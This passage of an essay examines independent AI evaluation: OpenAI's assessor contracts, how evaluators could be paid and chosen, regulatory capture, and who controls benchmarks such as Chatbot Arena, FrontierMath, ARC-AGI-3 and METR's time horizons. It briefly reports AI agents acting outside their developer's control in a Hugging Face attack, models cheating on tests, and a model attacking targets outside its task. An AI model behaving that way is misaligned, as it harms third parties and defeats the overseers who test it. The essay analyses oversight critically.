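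Apollo also can't publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so. This may work well if an engineer says that a monitor was switched off for a week, because there should be logs. But if the engineer says that a manager brushed aside a warning over lunch, there may be nothing to check. Boise State Public Radio reports that employees who aren't on the approved list can't have a substantive conversation with Apollo until Apollo has involved OpenAI. These restrictions protect the company from gossip, but they also give employees reason to expect that what they say may go back to their employer for confirmation.

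These terms fall short of what Altman promised, and Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". Balesni said that in his last week at OpenAI he saw auditors negotiating over small improvements in access, and asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public commitment. OpenAI responds that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. OpenAI and Transluce have already agreed that they intend to do a longer assessment, with broader access, in early 2027.

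The contracts also offer evidence about bargaining power. Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, signed the Forum's letter in September, but two months later Transluce accepted much less access than the minimum set out in the letter. It may have reasonably judged that a limited assessment was better than none and would make the next one easier to get. Thezvi similarly welcomes all four agreements as good work that nobody forced OpenAI to allow, but insists that they don't meet Altman's pledge. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* suggests there was more political pressure behind them, since OpenAI linked them to its commitments under the White House accord of September 2026.

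Thezvi's most important objection is that none of the four assessments will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Even an assessor with complete editorial freedom could be unable to answer a question that the company left out of the contract.

### How to pay and choose evaluators

Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI to a common fund. They calculate that companies with $19 billion to $100 billion of such spending would each contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million. An independent non-profit would run the fund, which would select and pay the assessors. Five companies paying $30 million each would raise $150 million, about twice the commitments that METR secured in six months.

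Such a levy would separate payer from auditor, as the central fund did in Gujarat. Its weak point is governance, because Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are developers, to start the fund and industry to have a say in running it. A developer might then influence which organisations qualify as assessors, even without paying them directly. A fund created by a legislature and supervised by a regulator would be better protected, though developers could lobby both bodies.

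Publicly funded evaluators don't need the company's money, but the company still controls their access to its models. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, had only limited time with Astra. These evaluators also depend on ministers, who may want good relations with AI companies or lose interest in the subject.

Random assignment would stop developers from choosing the evaluators they expect to be lenient. Because so few organisations are qualified, the draw for a particular kind of test might be among only three approved teams, each already checked for security and conflicts of interest. The developer would still learn who its assessor was, but couldn't insist on a different one. Koivula and Tlaie suggest a milder version, in which evaluators who work with a single company rotate after a set period.

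The cheapest reform is the Forum's ban on payment that depends on findings. It prevents a company from offering a bonus for a favourable report, but the evaluator still has a reason to please the company if it hopes to be hired again. Suppose an evaluator earns $200,000 per test and expects four more contracts from the same company. If a harsh report lowers the chance of each contract by a quarter, it costs the evaluator $200,000 on average, even though no contract mentions the findings. In Gujarat, a plant could likewise replace an auditor who reported too much pollution. A ban would therefore work better alongside a fund or random assignment than alone.

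None of these payment methods would have given METR more than six days at OpenAI. To get more time, evaluators need either a company willing to grant it or a legal right of access. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a law passed in Illinois that will require large developers to commission independent audits from 2028. If developers choose and pay those auditors themselves, they will repeat the arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

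### Can an evaluator be too distant?

Rules that keep evaluators away from companies could also deprive them of information they need. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. An evaluator who sees only the final model also can't investigate risks from models that a company uses only internally, or risks that depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every agent. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to be an embedded evaluator, but the METR and Redwood investigation supports the conclusion, since it relied on OpenAI's internal records and on a contact who knew the systems.

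The objection has less force against financial independence. Gujarat's auditors had to enter the plants to take readings, and they reported more honestly once the plants no longer chose or paid them. Similarly, OpenAI could give an evaluator a desk, a building pass and an account on its systems so that she could work close to the evidence, while a fund it didn't control paid her salary.

Rotation and limits on future jobs involve a harder trade-off. A new team needs time to learn how a company trains and monitors its models, and six days or even six weeks is not much. A permanent team would know more but might come to see the company's problems as the company's own staff do. Hiring former employees involves a similar trade-off. Miles Brundage once led policy research at OpenAI and now runs AVERI, an institute that develops methods for auditing AI companies. Someone with his experience knows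 what to ask for, and a rule that excluded former employees would lose that knowledge. Requiring them to sell their shares, or to stay off assessments of their old employer for a few years, would lose much less of it.

Technical measures can sometimes let an evaluator work closely with a company without revealing its tests. In AVERI's pilot with Google, an outside evaluator tested a Google model, and Google DeepMind staff wrote that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". MINT Research suggests that the pilot shows one way to give auditors secure access to non-public information. However, this method would not help an employee who wants to suggest a question without the company knowing.

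## How does technical expertise give people a say in what counts as safe?

Every proposal for choosing independent evaluators assumes that someone can tell who is qualified. An official who can't judge a bioweapons test has to rely on signs of skill, such as its author's degrees or former employers. Expertise therefore gives people a say only once others recognise it, and they sometimes overlook skilled people or trust unskilled ones.

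In "For a Sociology of Expertise" (2013), the sociologist Gil Eyal distinguishes experts, the people who claim authority over a kind of problem, from expertise, which is everything needed to solve it, including instruments, concepts and institutions as well as people. Eyal studied autism, where parents who worked alongside therapists became part of the expertise without having a professional title. Similarly, a test for dangerous biological abilities needs a biologist who can write hard questions and a version of the model that doesn't refuse to answer them. If officials credit the result to the developer alone, the biologist will gain little authority despite having supplied much of the expertise.

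### How AIDS activists became experts

People without scientific training have sometimes won a formal say in technical decisions. *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (Epstein, 1995) describes how American AIDS activists did this. In 1988, more than 1,000 people protested at the headquarters of the Food and Drug Administration, which approves drugs. Within a few years, activists were voting members of the committees that oversaw AIDS drug development at the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency.

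AIDS activists started by learning the technical language. Mark Harrington had studied German art and film and was writing film scripts when he discovered ACT UP. He stayed up one night listing the words he needed to understand, and the list grew into a 50-page glossary for other members. Douglas Richman, a virologist, recalled that Harrington's first lecture was so inaccurate that he would have punished a medical student for it, but that Harrington later became an important contributor. Another activist, Brenda Lein, had a mohawk and seven earrings in one ear, and researchers tended to assume she knew nothing until they heard her speak.

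The activists' knowledge alone might not have been enough. Researchers needed patients to enrol in their trials and follow the rules, and the activists had convinced the researchers that they spoke for those patients. The activists could also bring angry crowds if the researchers ignored them.

The activists also changed what counted as a good trial. Many researchers wanted "clean" data from similar patients who took no other drugs, because this makes a drug's effect easier to isolate. Terry Sutton hoped a new drug would stop an eye infection from blinding him, but he couldn't join its trial because he had already taken another drug for the infection. Activists argued that such rules led patients to lie about their histories or secretly take other medicines, which made the data messier. Alvan Feinstein, a professor at Yale, had already contrasted "fastidious" trials with "pragmatic" ones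 that reflect ordinary medical practice. Activists sided with the pragmatic view, which gained them allies with credentials, and they won support for trials that admitted a wider range of patients and let them take other medicines.

Researchers already disagree about how well benchmarks predict what happens when ordinary people use a model. Groups with little technical standing could try to use this disagreement to influence AI testing. A civil rights organisation, for example, could supply evidence about the people a benchmark overlooks.

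But the leading activists were mostly white, middle-class, well-educated men, and gay communities already had organisations and fundraising experience. As the activists learned more, some moved towards the fastidious view they had once attacked. Epstein describes a growing divide between "lay expert" activists and "lay lay" ones, and one former activist said she had never represented people with AIDS, only activists. Epstein found little or no evidence that researchers had fundamentally co-opted the insiders, but learning to speak like an expert had probably changed what some of them wanted.

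The activists also had leverage that is hard to copy, because drug researchers couldn't run a trial without patients. An AI developer can train and test a model without the consent of the job applicants it will later screen, so those applicants would lack this leverage even if they mastered the technical vocabulary.

### When officials defer to industry's experts

Industry experts often already have the recognition that AIDS activists had to win, and officials may defer to these experts too readily. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, define regulatory capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. Both conditions must hold, so a rule that companies lobbied for isn't capture if it serves the public interest.

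*Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2013) proposed a subtler form of capture than bribery to explain why American financial regulators were friendly to banks before the 2008 crisis. According to ProMarket's summary, Kwak argued that the financial industry had convinced regulators that deregulation was good for the public. He thought that regulators more readily adopt the views of people they see as members of their own group, people they know socially, and people of higher status. Status can be intellectual as well as social or economic, so a regulator who defers to a famous engineer may sincerely believe she is following the best evidence. The idea resembles symbolic capital, but Kwak used it to explain how public policy might be distorted.

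Kwak acknowledged that cultural capture is hard to prove. In a blog post, *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture* (2013), he wrote that the hard part had been distinguishing it from ordinary ideology. In *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, Kwak (2016) conceded that regulatory decisions have too many causes to isolate this one easily, and that data on social ties are scarce. Researchers also haven't agreed on a definition. *Cultural capture among regulators*, a systematic review of 39 works, found seven descriptions of it and ten proposed mechanisms.

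Wei and colleagues looked for capture in American policy on general-purpose AI. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, one of them with a group. Two were with current or former congressional staff, five with academics or other researchers, six with people in American think tanks, advocacy groups or foundations, and four with people in European or British ones. The team did not contact anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. They showed each interviewee a list of ways industry might influence policy and asked which mattered most. The table gives the six most common answers.

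| Channel | Interviews that named it | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies steer attention towards certain problems, measures or kinds of rule |
| Advocacy | 13 | Companies lobby officials, including at private meetings and dinners |
| Academic capture | 10 | Companies fund researchers or supply compute they need |
| Information management | 9 | Companies withhold information or publish favourable examples |
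| Cultural capture through status | 7 | Officials defer to people with high technical or social standing |
| Media capture | 7 | Companies pay for content or co-host events with news outlets |

Four interviews named donations and gifts. Only one named procedural obstruction, where a company deliberately slows a process down, and one named information overload.

The examples of status were mostly about who counts as an expert. One interviewee described executives who dismissed outside experts as old and out of date, and who claimed that the engineers who build AI understand it too well to fear it. Another said companies promoted influential people who might not understand the technology. A third thought politicians liked to be close to "the cool tech CEO". Only the second interviewee questioned the skill of the people officials listen to.

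Companies can use real expertise to set the terms of a debate. A congressional source compared this to debating strategy with the military using the military's own statistics, which the military knows better and can produce more easily. If a committee spends its time on how to measure a model's hacking ability, a housing charity may have little to say, even if it has strong views on whether the model should be released. Governments do need technical detail to write rules that work, as Wei and colleagues acknowledge.

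These interviews are good evidence that people close to AI policy notice such channels, and they help explain how the channels work. They can't show how often a channel operates or whether it changed a law. Agenda-setting came up in about twice as many interviews as status, but it isn't necessarily twice as powerful, and the list may have prompted some answers. The count of seven interviews for status could be too low, because officials may defer to a famous engineer without realising it, or too high, because people who lose an argument may prefer to blame the winner's prestige.

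Most interviewees did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy. They worried more about weak rules, or none, than about big companies using strict rules to keep out competitors. They would have struggled to agree on whether capture had occurred, because they named 14 different goals for regulation, and people must decide which goals matter before they can judge an outcome to be bad for the public.

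### How a community shaped which risks counted

Experts outside the companies have shared assumptions too. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, examines a community that grew up around effective altruism and a concern with existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival. The paper describes how this community's epistemic culture, its way of producing knowledge and deciding what to believe, spread through online forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions.

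A student might read about the dangers of AI in a campus group, decide on a career reducing them, and join a company that builds language models. In her spare time, she might read safety papers on the AI safety community's forums. Forecasts of when AI will match human abilities could make her work seem more urgent. Funders can also offer prizes for answers to questions they choose. In 2022, the FTX Future Fund, backed by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, supported many of the community's projects before his exchange went bankrupt. Catastrophic risks can gain prominence because people who study them find more colleagues, money and jobs, even if nobody suppresses research on other risks.

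The AI safety community also has its own ways of recognising expertise. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that working on alignment professionally isn't enough to join the AI Alignment Forum, where many researchers publish. People must first earn existing members' trust. Transformer also reports that Coefficient Giving, a funder with roots in effective altruism, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder, which makes its criticism of the field somewhat more credible.

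Safety researchers had practical reasons for building a separate system. David Krueger, an AI professor, told Transformer that until recently most academics had dismissed the field as "very fringe". Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research complained that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper. Like the AIDS activists, these researchers lacked recognition from established experts, but they could often get money and readers from people who already shared their concerns, whereas the activists had to persuade scientists who disagreed with them. Transformer quotes a group of researchers who fear that this encourages groupthink in studies of "scheming", where an AI system secretly pursues its own aims. They warn of confirmation bias, comparing these studies to research on ape language 50 years ago.

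Critics often grouped as the AI ethics community object to the resulting priorities and put first the harms that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination. An AI ethics researcher told Wei and colleagues that the focus on generating text and images leaves police, military and surveillance uses neglected. The Computer Says Maybe podcast episode *AI Safety’s Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed* describes the safety field as a community that sustains itself by reproducing its own sense of urgency. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* traces the fear of machine domination back to a 1960 essay by the mathematician Norbert Wiener. On that view, the danger comes from the machine's abilities, regardless of how anyone uses it. But a biased hiring tool is dangerous because of how employers use it, so a test of the model alone could easily miss the harm.

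The dispute affects what "safety" means. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that simply defining safety research as any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI conflicts with how people and organisations in the field talk.

Researchers concerned with catastrophic risk reply that nobody can wait for a documented case if the first one might kill a great many people. They also say the two concerns need not compete, since outside testing and honest reporting help with both. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face strengthened their argument, because AI agents acting outside their developer's control had done real damage. The critics are still right that evaluators have limited time, and testing for biological weapons risks leaves less of it for other work.

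Technical skill isn't enough to decide how to divide that time. An engineer may be the best person to say whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, but she has no special authority to weigh a small chance of catastrophe against the certainty of unfair hiring decisions. People who have lost jobs because of a biased system know things about that harm that she doesn't, much as AIDS patients knew why people broke the rules of drug trials.

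### From a small group to company policy

The idea of a responsible scaling policy started with a few technical experts and spread widely. In 2023 ARC Evals, now called METR, proposed that every developer state which dangerous abilities it could handle with its existing protections, and when it would be too dangerous to continue. According to Transformer, METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI.

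Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and the other company frameworks that METR later counted are broadly similar.

ARC Evals had this influence without owning a frontier model, but Transformer notes that METR's founder and several of its researchers came from frontier companies. They knew how developers worked and presumably whom to talk to, so their success doesn't show that an expert without such connections could have done the same.

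The companies also adopted the idea largely on their own terms, since each set its own thresholds. The original proposal was about when it would be too dangerous to continue, but OpenAI's framework lets the company sell even a model at the highest level, such as Astra, once it considers the safeguards adequate.

Some of Wei's interviewees saw such policies as a way for companies to influence the law. One said that announcements like Anthropic's "essentially" set the agenda for regulation. A congressional source suggested that large companies might want lawmakers to make their existing practices mandatory, because this would require little change from them while forcing competitors to catch up. California's Senate Bill 53 partly fits that description because it lets companies set the thresholds. The law also made a voluntary promise enforceable, which was a real change regardless of who wanted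 it.

METR therefore seems to have influenced the form of these policies much more than their content. Stronger evidence of its influence would be a company adopting a stricter limit than it wanted at METR's request. Companies under pressure from governments in 2023 might have written similar policies without METR, though perhaps later and with less attention to dangerous capabilities.

### People who change employers

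A company that lacks recognised experts can hire them. In "Social Capital for Hire?" (2010), Gina Dokko and Lori Rosenkopf studied engineers who changed employers in the American wireless industry and concluded that a company could gain influence in standards committees by recruiting engineers who already had good connections there. The engineers brought their relationships as well as their skills, so a company might get its proposals considered without improving them.

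People also move between governments, research institutes and AI companies. Christiano went from OpenAI to the Alignment Research Center and later became head of safety at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the British prime minister, was leading Anthropic's international affairs by October 2026. That month, he praised the British government's plan for a biosecurity laboratory that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind will support (Reid, 2026, *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*). The same announcement included extra money for the UK AI Security Institute, which tests those companies' models.

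Some people hold several positions at once. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced in September 2026 that Leung would leave her full-time posts as the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser, citing personal circumstances. She would become the institute's vice-chair, advise a government AI taskforce on security, and take a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution.

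We can't tell from a list of jobs why someone took them, or whether they favoured a former or future employer. Christiano could have brought OpenAI's assumptions into government, or helped officials see which of the company's claims to doubt. Researchers could compare how often officials sided with a company before and after it hired one of their colleagues, and look at similar companies that hired no officials. But the field is so small that they would have few cases.

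Wei's interviewees disagreed about how much these moves matter. Several mentioned lobbying firms that had hired former congressional staff to work for AI companies. One recalled that Senator Chuck Schumer's top aide had left to work on public policy at Microsoft, which was later the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's AI forums. The timing suggests a connection, but Microsoft was one of the largest companies in the industry and might have had two seats anyway.

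Industry can also pay for experts who work inside government. A congressional source said offices with more technical staff, some of them funded by industry, were sometimes less likely to support the most extreme forms of regulation. Those staff may have absorbed the industry's outlook or spotted proposals that wouldn't work. Ethics offices could check who pays the staff and where they worked before, but one interviewee said these offices often know too little about AI companies to review conflicts of interest properly.

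## Who decides which benchmarks count and how they are scored?

An expert who writes a benchmark can influence AI research long after changing jobs, because other people keep using the test. But the author rarely controls all of it. Separate organisations could choose the task, supply the data, build the harness (the software that runs a model through the test and gives it tools and memory), set the scoring rule and decide when the test is no longer worth using. One of them may be the developer of the model being tested.

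### How a few datasets came to define the tasks

Before chatbots, most machine learning benchmarks were datasets with an answer key. For example, a system counted as good at face recognition if its answers matched the labels in a dataset of faces, so the dataset defined the task in practice.

*Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) examined 43,140 uses of benchmark datasets in research papers. Datasets introduced by twelve institutions accounted for more than half of those uses, and the concentration was growing. The Gini coefficient, which would be 0 if every institution's datasets were used equally and 1 if only one institution's were used, had recently passed 0.80.

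Building a large dataset is expensive and may require data that few organisations hold, such as medical records. Once it exists, everyone can use it, which helps poorer laboratories compete. But because reviewers recognise famous datasets, researchers have a reason to reuse one even when another would suit the problem better. Only 7.49% of papers on image generation tested their systems on a dataset made for image generation. Koch and colleagues suspect a Matthew effect here too, in which successful benchmarks and the elite institutions behind them gain outsized standing.

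A dataset's funders may have their own reasons for wanting a task solved. Of the eight datasets that face recognition researchers used most, four had funding only from companies, the US military or the Chinese government. That doesn't prove that the funders steered the field, a question Koch and colleagues leave open. Their figures stop in 2021 and come from a catalogue that volunteers helped to compile. The figures do show that creating a benchmark doesn't ensure that researchers will use it. Most research communities created more datasets than they borrowed from other tasks, but most of their papers used the borrowed ones.

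### Who gets to practise on Chatbot Arena

The public sets the tasks on Chatbot Arena, a website launched in 2023. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for one. A statistical model turns the votes into ratings, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. The operator, LMArena, still decides which models appear, how often, and which scores to publish.

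In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued that LMArena's decisions favoured a few big companies. A developer could privately test many versions of a model, release the one voters liked best, and leave the other scores unpublished. Meta tested 27 private versions on the site shortly before releasing its Llama 4 models, and Google tested ten in early 2025. The researchers found no private versions from academic laboratories.

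Testing many versions of a model can raise the top score through luck alone, because every rating rests on a limited number of votes. Suppose a developer tests 27 equally good versions, and the typical error in a rating is 10 points. The highest-rated version will, on average, score about 20 points too high. If the versions do differ, the developer also learns which one suits Arena voters, and that advantage remains however many people vote.

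Singh and colleagues tried this on the site. Two identical copies of one model scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of another model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. Chance could explain both gaps, since the margins of error were roughly ±20 to 30 points. The size of the effect is also unclear from their simulations, because the paper reports a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another.

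In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena estimated the gain from private testing at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, fading to zero as new votes arrive. It objected that the critics' simulated gains depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions varied. It also said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test privately. Several of the critics worked for Cohere, an AI company that LMArena had helped to test nine unreleased models in 2025.

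This reply is convincing about luck, since new votes do correct a lucky score. But developers still gain an advantage by choosing the version that voters prefer. LMArena defends this practice as helping developers find their best model, a defence that depends on voters reliably preferring better models and not being easily won over by, say, flattery. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, was disappointed that LMArena's first responses didn't address unpublished scores. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said of Llama 4 that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) quotes him as evidence that developers game benchmarks.

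Developers also get data from the Arena, because they can usually record the questions visitors ask their models. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models shared 29.7%. LMArena complained that the paper put open models at under 9%, but that figure covers only fully open-source models. Adding the open-weight models gives 38.6%, close to LMArena's 40.9%.

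Arena data can be valuable to developers. When the researchers trained a model on a mixture that was 70% Arena data, its win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test based on Arena questions, was 49.9%, compared with 23.5% for a version trained without any. The model improved little on other tasks. LMArena replied that the result is not reliable evidence about human voters, because ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge. The result is still evidence that a developer can greatly improve a model's performance on one kind of test without making the model much better in general.

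Cohere competes with the companies its researchers criticised, though *The Leaderboard Illusion* was later accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. LMArena also made some concessions, promising to mark retired models and, if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, to call the model's score provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. It did not promise to publish every private score, the first change on the critics' list.

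### Who owns the questions in FrontierMath

A developer can also pay for a benchmark's questions. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians. When OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, it advertised the model's score on the benchmark. According to Branford and Kraft, the two organisations had agreed not to disclose their partnership until then, and OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal.

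Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, said in January 2025 that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder for the right to tell the mathematicians about OpenAI's role. He confirmed that OpenAI had access to a large part of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI said that OpenAI owned the problems it had commissioned, and that Epoch AI would withhold some material from OpenAI to check scores independently.

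Branford and Kraft go too far when they write that behaviour like this "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation", because material that the developer hasn't seen can still be used to check whether a model has memorised the answers. But OpenAI could have benefited without training on the problems. A company that has seen them knows what kind of mathematics to practise, and can choose the version of its model that does best on them. A held-back set of similar problems wouldn't expose either advantage. The secrecy also meant that mathematicians who might have objected to working for OpenAI couldn't take its role into account.

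### Two harnesses, two scores for Astra

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar games by playing them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long histories, so the model can build on its earlier work. The higher-scoring run also cost less, at $19,000 rather than $26,000.

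OpenAI had already objected to the official harness in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The two settings let the older GPT-5.6 Sol keep its reasoning and compress its history. These features can affect scores more than reasoning effort does. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points higher than in the Standard harness with maximum reasoning.

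Both harnesses are defensible. A customer who will run Astra with OpenAI's software wants to know how well the two work together. Someone comparing models from several companies needs to give them all the same tools, and ARC Prize treats the Standard score as the one for such comparisons.

The confusion arose because news coverage, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% in the Standard harness. In the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. If OpenAI's settings would also have tripled Sol's score, it would have scored roughly 23% against Astra's 99.9%. Astra was far better either way, but the mixed comparison credits the model with some of the harness's effect.

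OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, used the 99.9% score and quoted Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize calling Astra "the best model we've ever tested". OpenAI could thus choose which score to advertise and benefit from the test-maker's reputation, but it couldn't stop ARC Prize from publishing the lower score.

### How METR's hours became a common measure

METR doesn't build frontier models, yet people who do now describe progress in its units. To calculate a model's time horizon, METR first times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then has the model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to the results:

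chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs to complete the task, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If h is four hours and b is 1, the model has an 80% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 20% chance of completing a sixteen-hour one. The hours measure how long the work takes a person, so the model might finish a four-hour task in minutes.

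In 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* and the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* both used METR's measure to discuss the pace of progress. The measure probably spread partly because people who have never seen a benchmark can understand an hour of work, and because it let METR put models from different companies and years on one chart. METR's reputation may also have helped, but nobody knows how the same chart would have been received from an unknown organization.

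When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, its estimate of the model's time horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating. A model cheats if it gets a passing result by exploiting the test instead of doing the task as intended. The higher estimate is about 24 times the lower. If time horizons double every four months, as Anthropic estimated, that gap equals about a year and a half of progress.

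Someone who wants a model to write reliable software should count cheating as failure, but someone worried about what a model could do to get its way might not, since finding a flaw in a test takes skill. METR itself didn't consider the June figures robust, and it had already warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

Even so, METR's time horizon is the strongest evidence against the view that only the owners of models decide how they are measured. OpenAI supplied the model, but METR chose the tasks, the unit and how to treat cheating. In Adan and colleagues' terms, METR had design authority without owning the infrastructure. If a developer refused it early access, METR could still test the model after release and publish a figure. But METR mainly influences how people describe progress. A developer can accept its figure without agreeing that a time horizon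 of any particular length is too dangerous.

### Who can retire a benchmark?

SWE-bench Verified measures how well models fix real bugs in open-source software, using automated tests to check each repair. OpenAI helped create it in 2024 by having programmers vet problems from an older academic benchmark. In February 2026 the company published an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had faulty tests that rejected correct repairs, and some of the problems had appeared in leading models' training data. OpenAI withdrew its support for the benchmark, and also dropped SWE-bench Pro after auditing it.

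The first audit found about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. A score well above 84% could therefore reflect a model's memory of the expected repairs as well as its skill.

OpenAI may have had a commercial reason to stop using SWE-bench Verified, because a leading company gains little from a test on which cheaper rivals score nearly as well. But the case against the benchmark doesn't depend on trusting OpenAI. Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026, and Branford and Kraft, who are deeply suspicious of large developers, also criticise companies for tailoring their systems to SWE-bench.

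OpenAI could stop reporting its own scores on the test, leaving outsiders to pay for the comparison themselves, but it couldn't stop others from running it. A company that owns a tool the benchmark depends on has more power. RealToxicityPrompts, a benchmark for hateful and toxic language, relies on a scoring service called the Perspective API, which is due to close. Researchers will then need another way to score answers, and their new results may not be comparable with the old ones.

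### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

A benchmark with good data and a fair harness can still measure the wrong thing. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked whether safety benchmarks measured anything separate from general ability. They scored the general ability of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. Then they compared the models' ranking on ability with their ranking on each safety benchmark, where a higher score meant a safer model. A correlation of 100% would mean the two rankings were identical.

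| Benchmark | What it is supposed to measure | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Chatbot Arena | Giving answers that people prefer | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| TAP | Resisting automated attempts to obtain harmful answers | −42.8% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
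| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the safety benchmarks Ren and colleagues studied closely tracked models' general ability. A developer could improve its results on these by training a bigger model and then present the improvement as progress on safety, which they call safetywashing. On benchmarks that correlated negatively with ability, more capable models did worse.

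The scoring rule can determine how closely a benchmark's results track accuracy. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. On the same set of questions, one common measure of calibration, the Brier score, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while another, root mean square calibration error, had a correlation of 20.1%. The Brier score includes an extra term, p(1 − p), where p is the share of correct answers at a given level of confidence. As p rises from 50% to 90%, this term falls from 0.25 to 0.09, so a more accurate model can get a better (lower) Brier score without being better calibrated.

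Developers can also ignore a benchmark's intended use. BBQ tests for social bias with ambiguous questions and includes unambiguous ones for contrast. Results on the unambiguous questions mostly track ability, but Ren and colleagues found that Google DeepMind reported them as a safety measure. They also suspect that people more readily accept work as safety research when it comes from a safety team or a famous safety researcher. They didn't test this, but someone could by changing the author names on a paper, as Huber and colleagues did in finance.

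A benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with capability. If more capable models are more truthful, a good test of truthfulness should show it. But such a test is a poor guide to whether a developer has done anything for safety beyond making its model more capable. The models in the study are now old, and newer ones might give different correlations.

The finding matters most for Chatbot Arena, where a high rating partly reflects ability and so is weak evidence of safety. It doesn't count against ARC-AGI-3 or METR's time horizon, which openly measure ability. A low correlation with ability also doesn't make a safety test sufficient. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model and cited a new test in which Astra never went beyond its authorised target, while GPT-5.6 Sol without production safeguards did so 48% of the time. But Astra sometimes attacked targets outside its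 task in the UK AI Security Institute's hacking exercises.

### Is benchmarking a closed circle?

Branford and Kraft argue that such problems come from the system rather than from a few cheats. They draw on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who held that ordinary, well-meant behaviour can add up to oppression. In their view, smaller laboratories must compete on tests that others control, and researchers who pursue different goals get little recognition. They call this an avoidable structural injustice, meaning that powerful organisations could change the system but don't. They write that AI research is caught in a "closed cycle" because the same people build AI systems, decide how to evaluate them and benefit from their use.

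FrontierMath fits this description well, since OpenAI paid for the problems, owned them and advertised its score. Chatbot Arena also fits in one respect, because visitors' unpaid votes and questions became useful data for wealthy companies. LMArena's concessions support the claim that some of the unfairness was avoidable. They also show that critics can win changes, although these critics had a company's backing and data on two million Arena contests.

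ARC Prize and METR are harder to fit into a closed cycle because neither sells a frontier model and both produced figures that a developer couldn't control. Branford and Kraft could fairly answer that long software tasks and abstract games still reflect what the AI industry cares about. METR can be independent of OpenAI and still share its view of which abilities matter, and a time horizon is of little use to a tenant wrongly refused a flat by an automated system.

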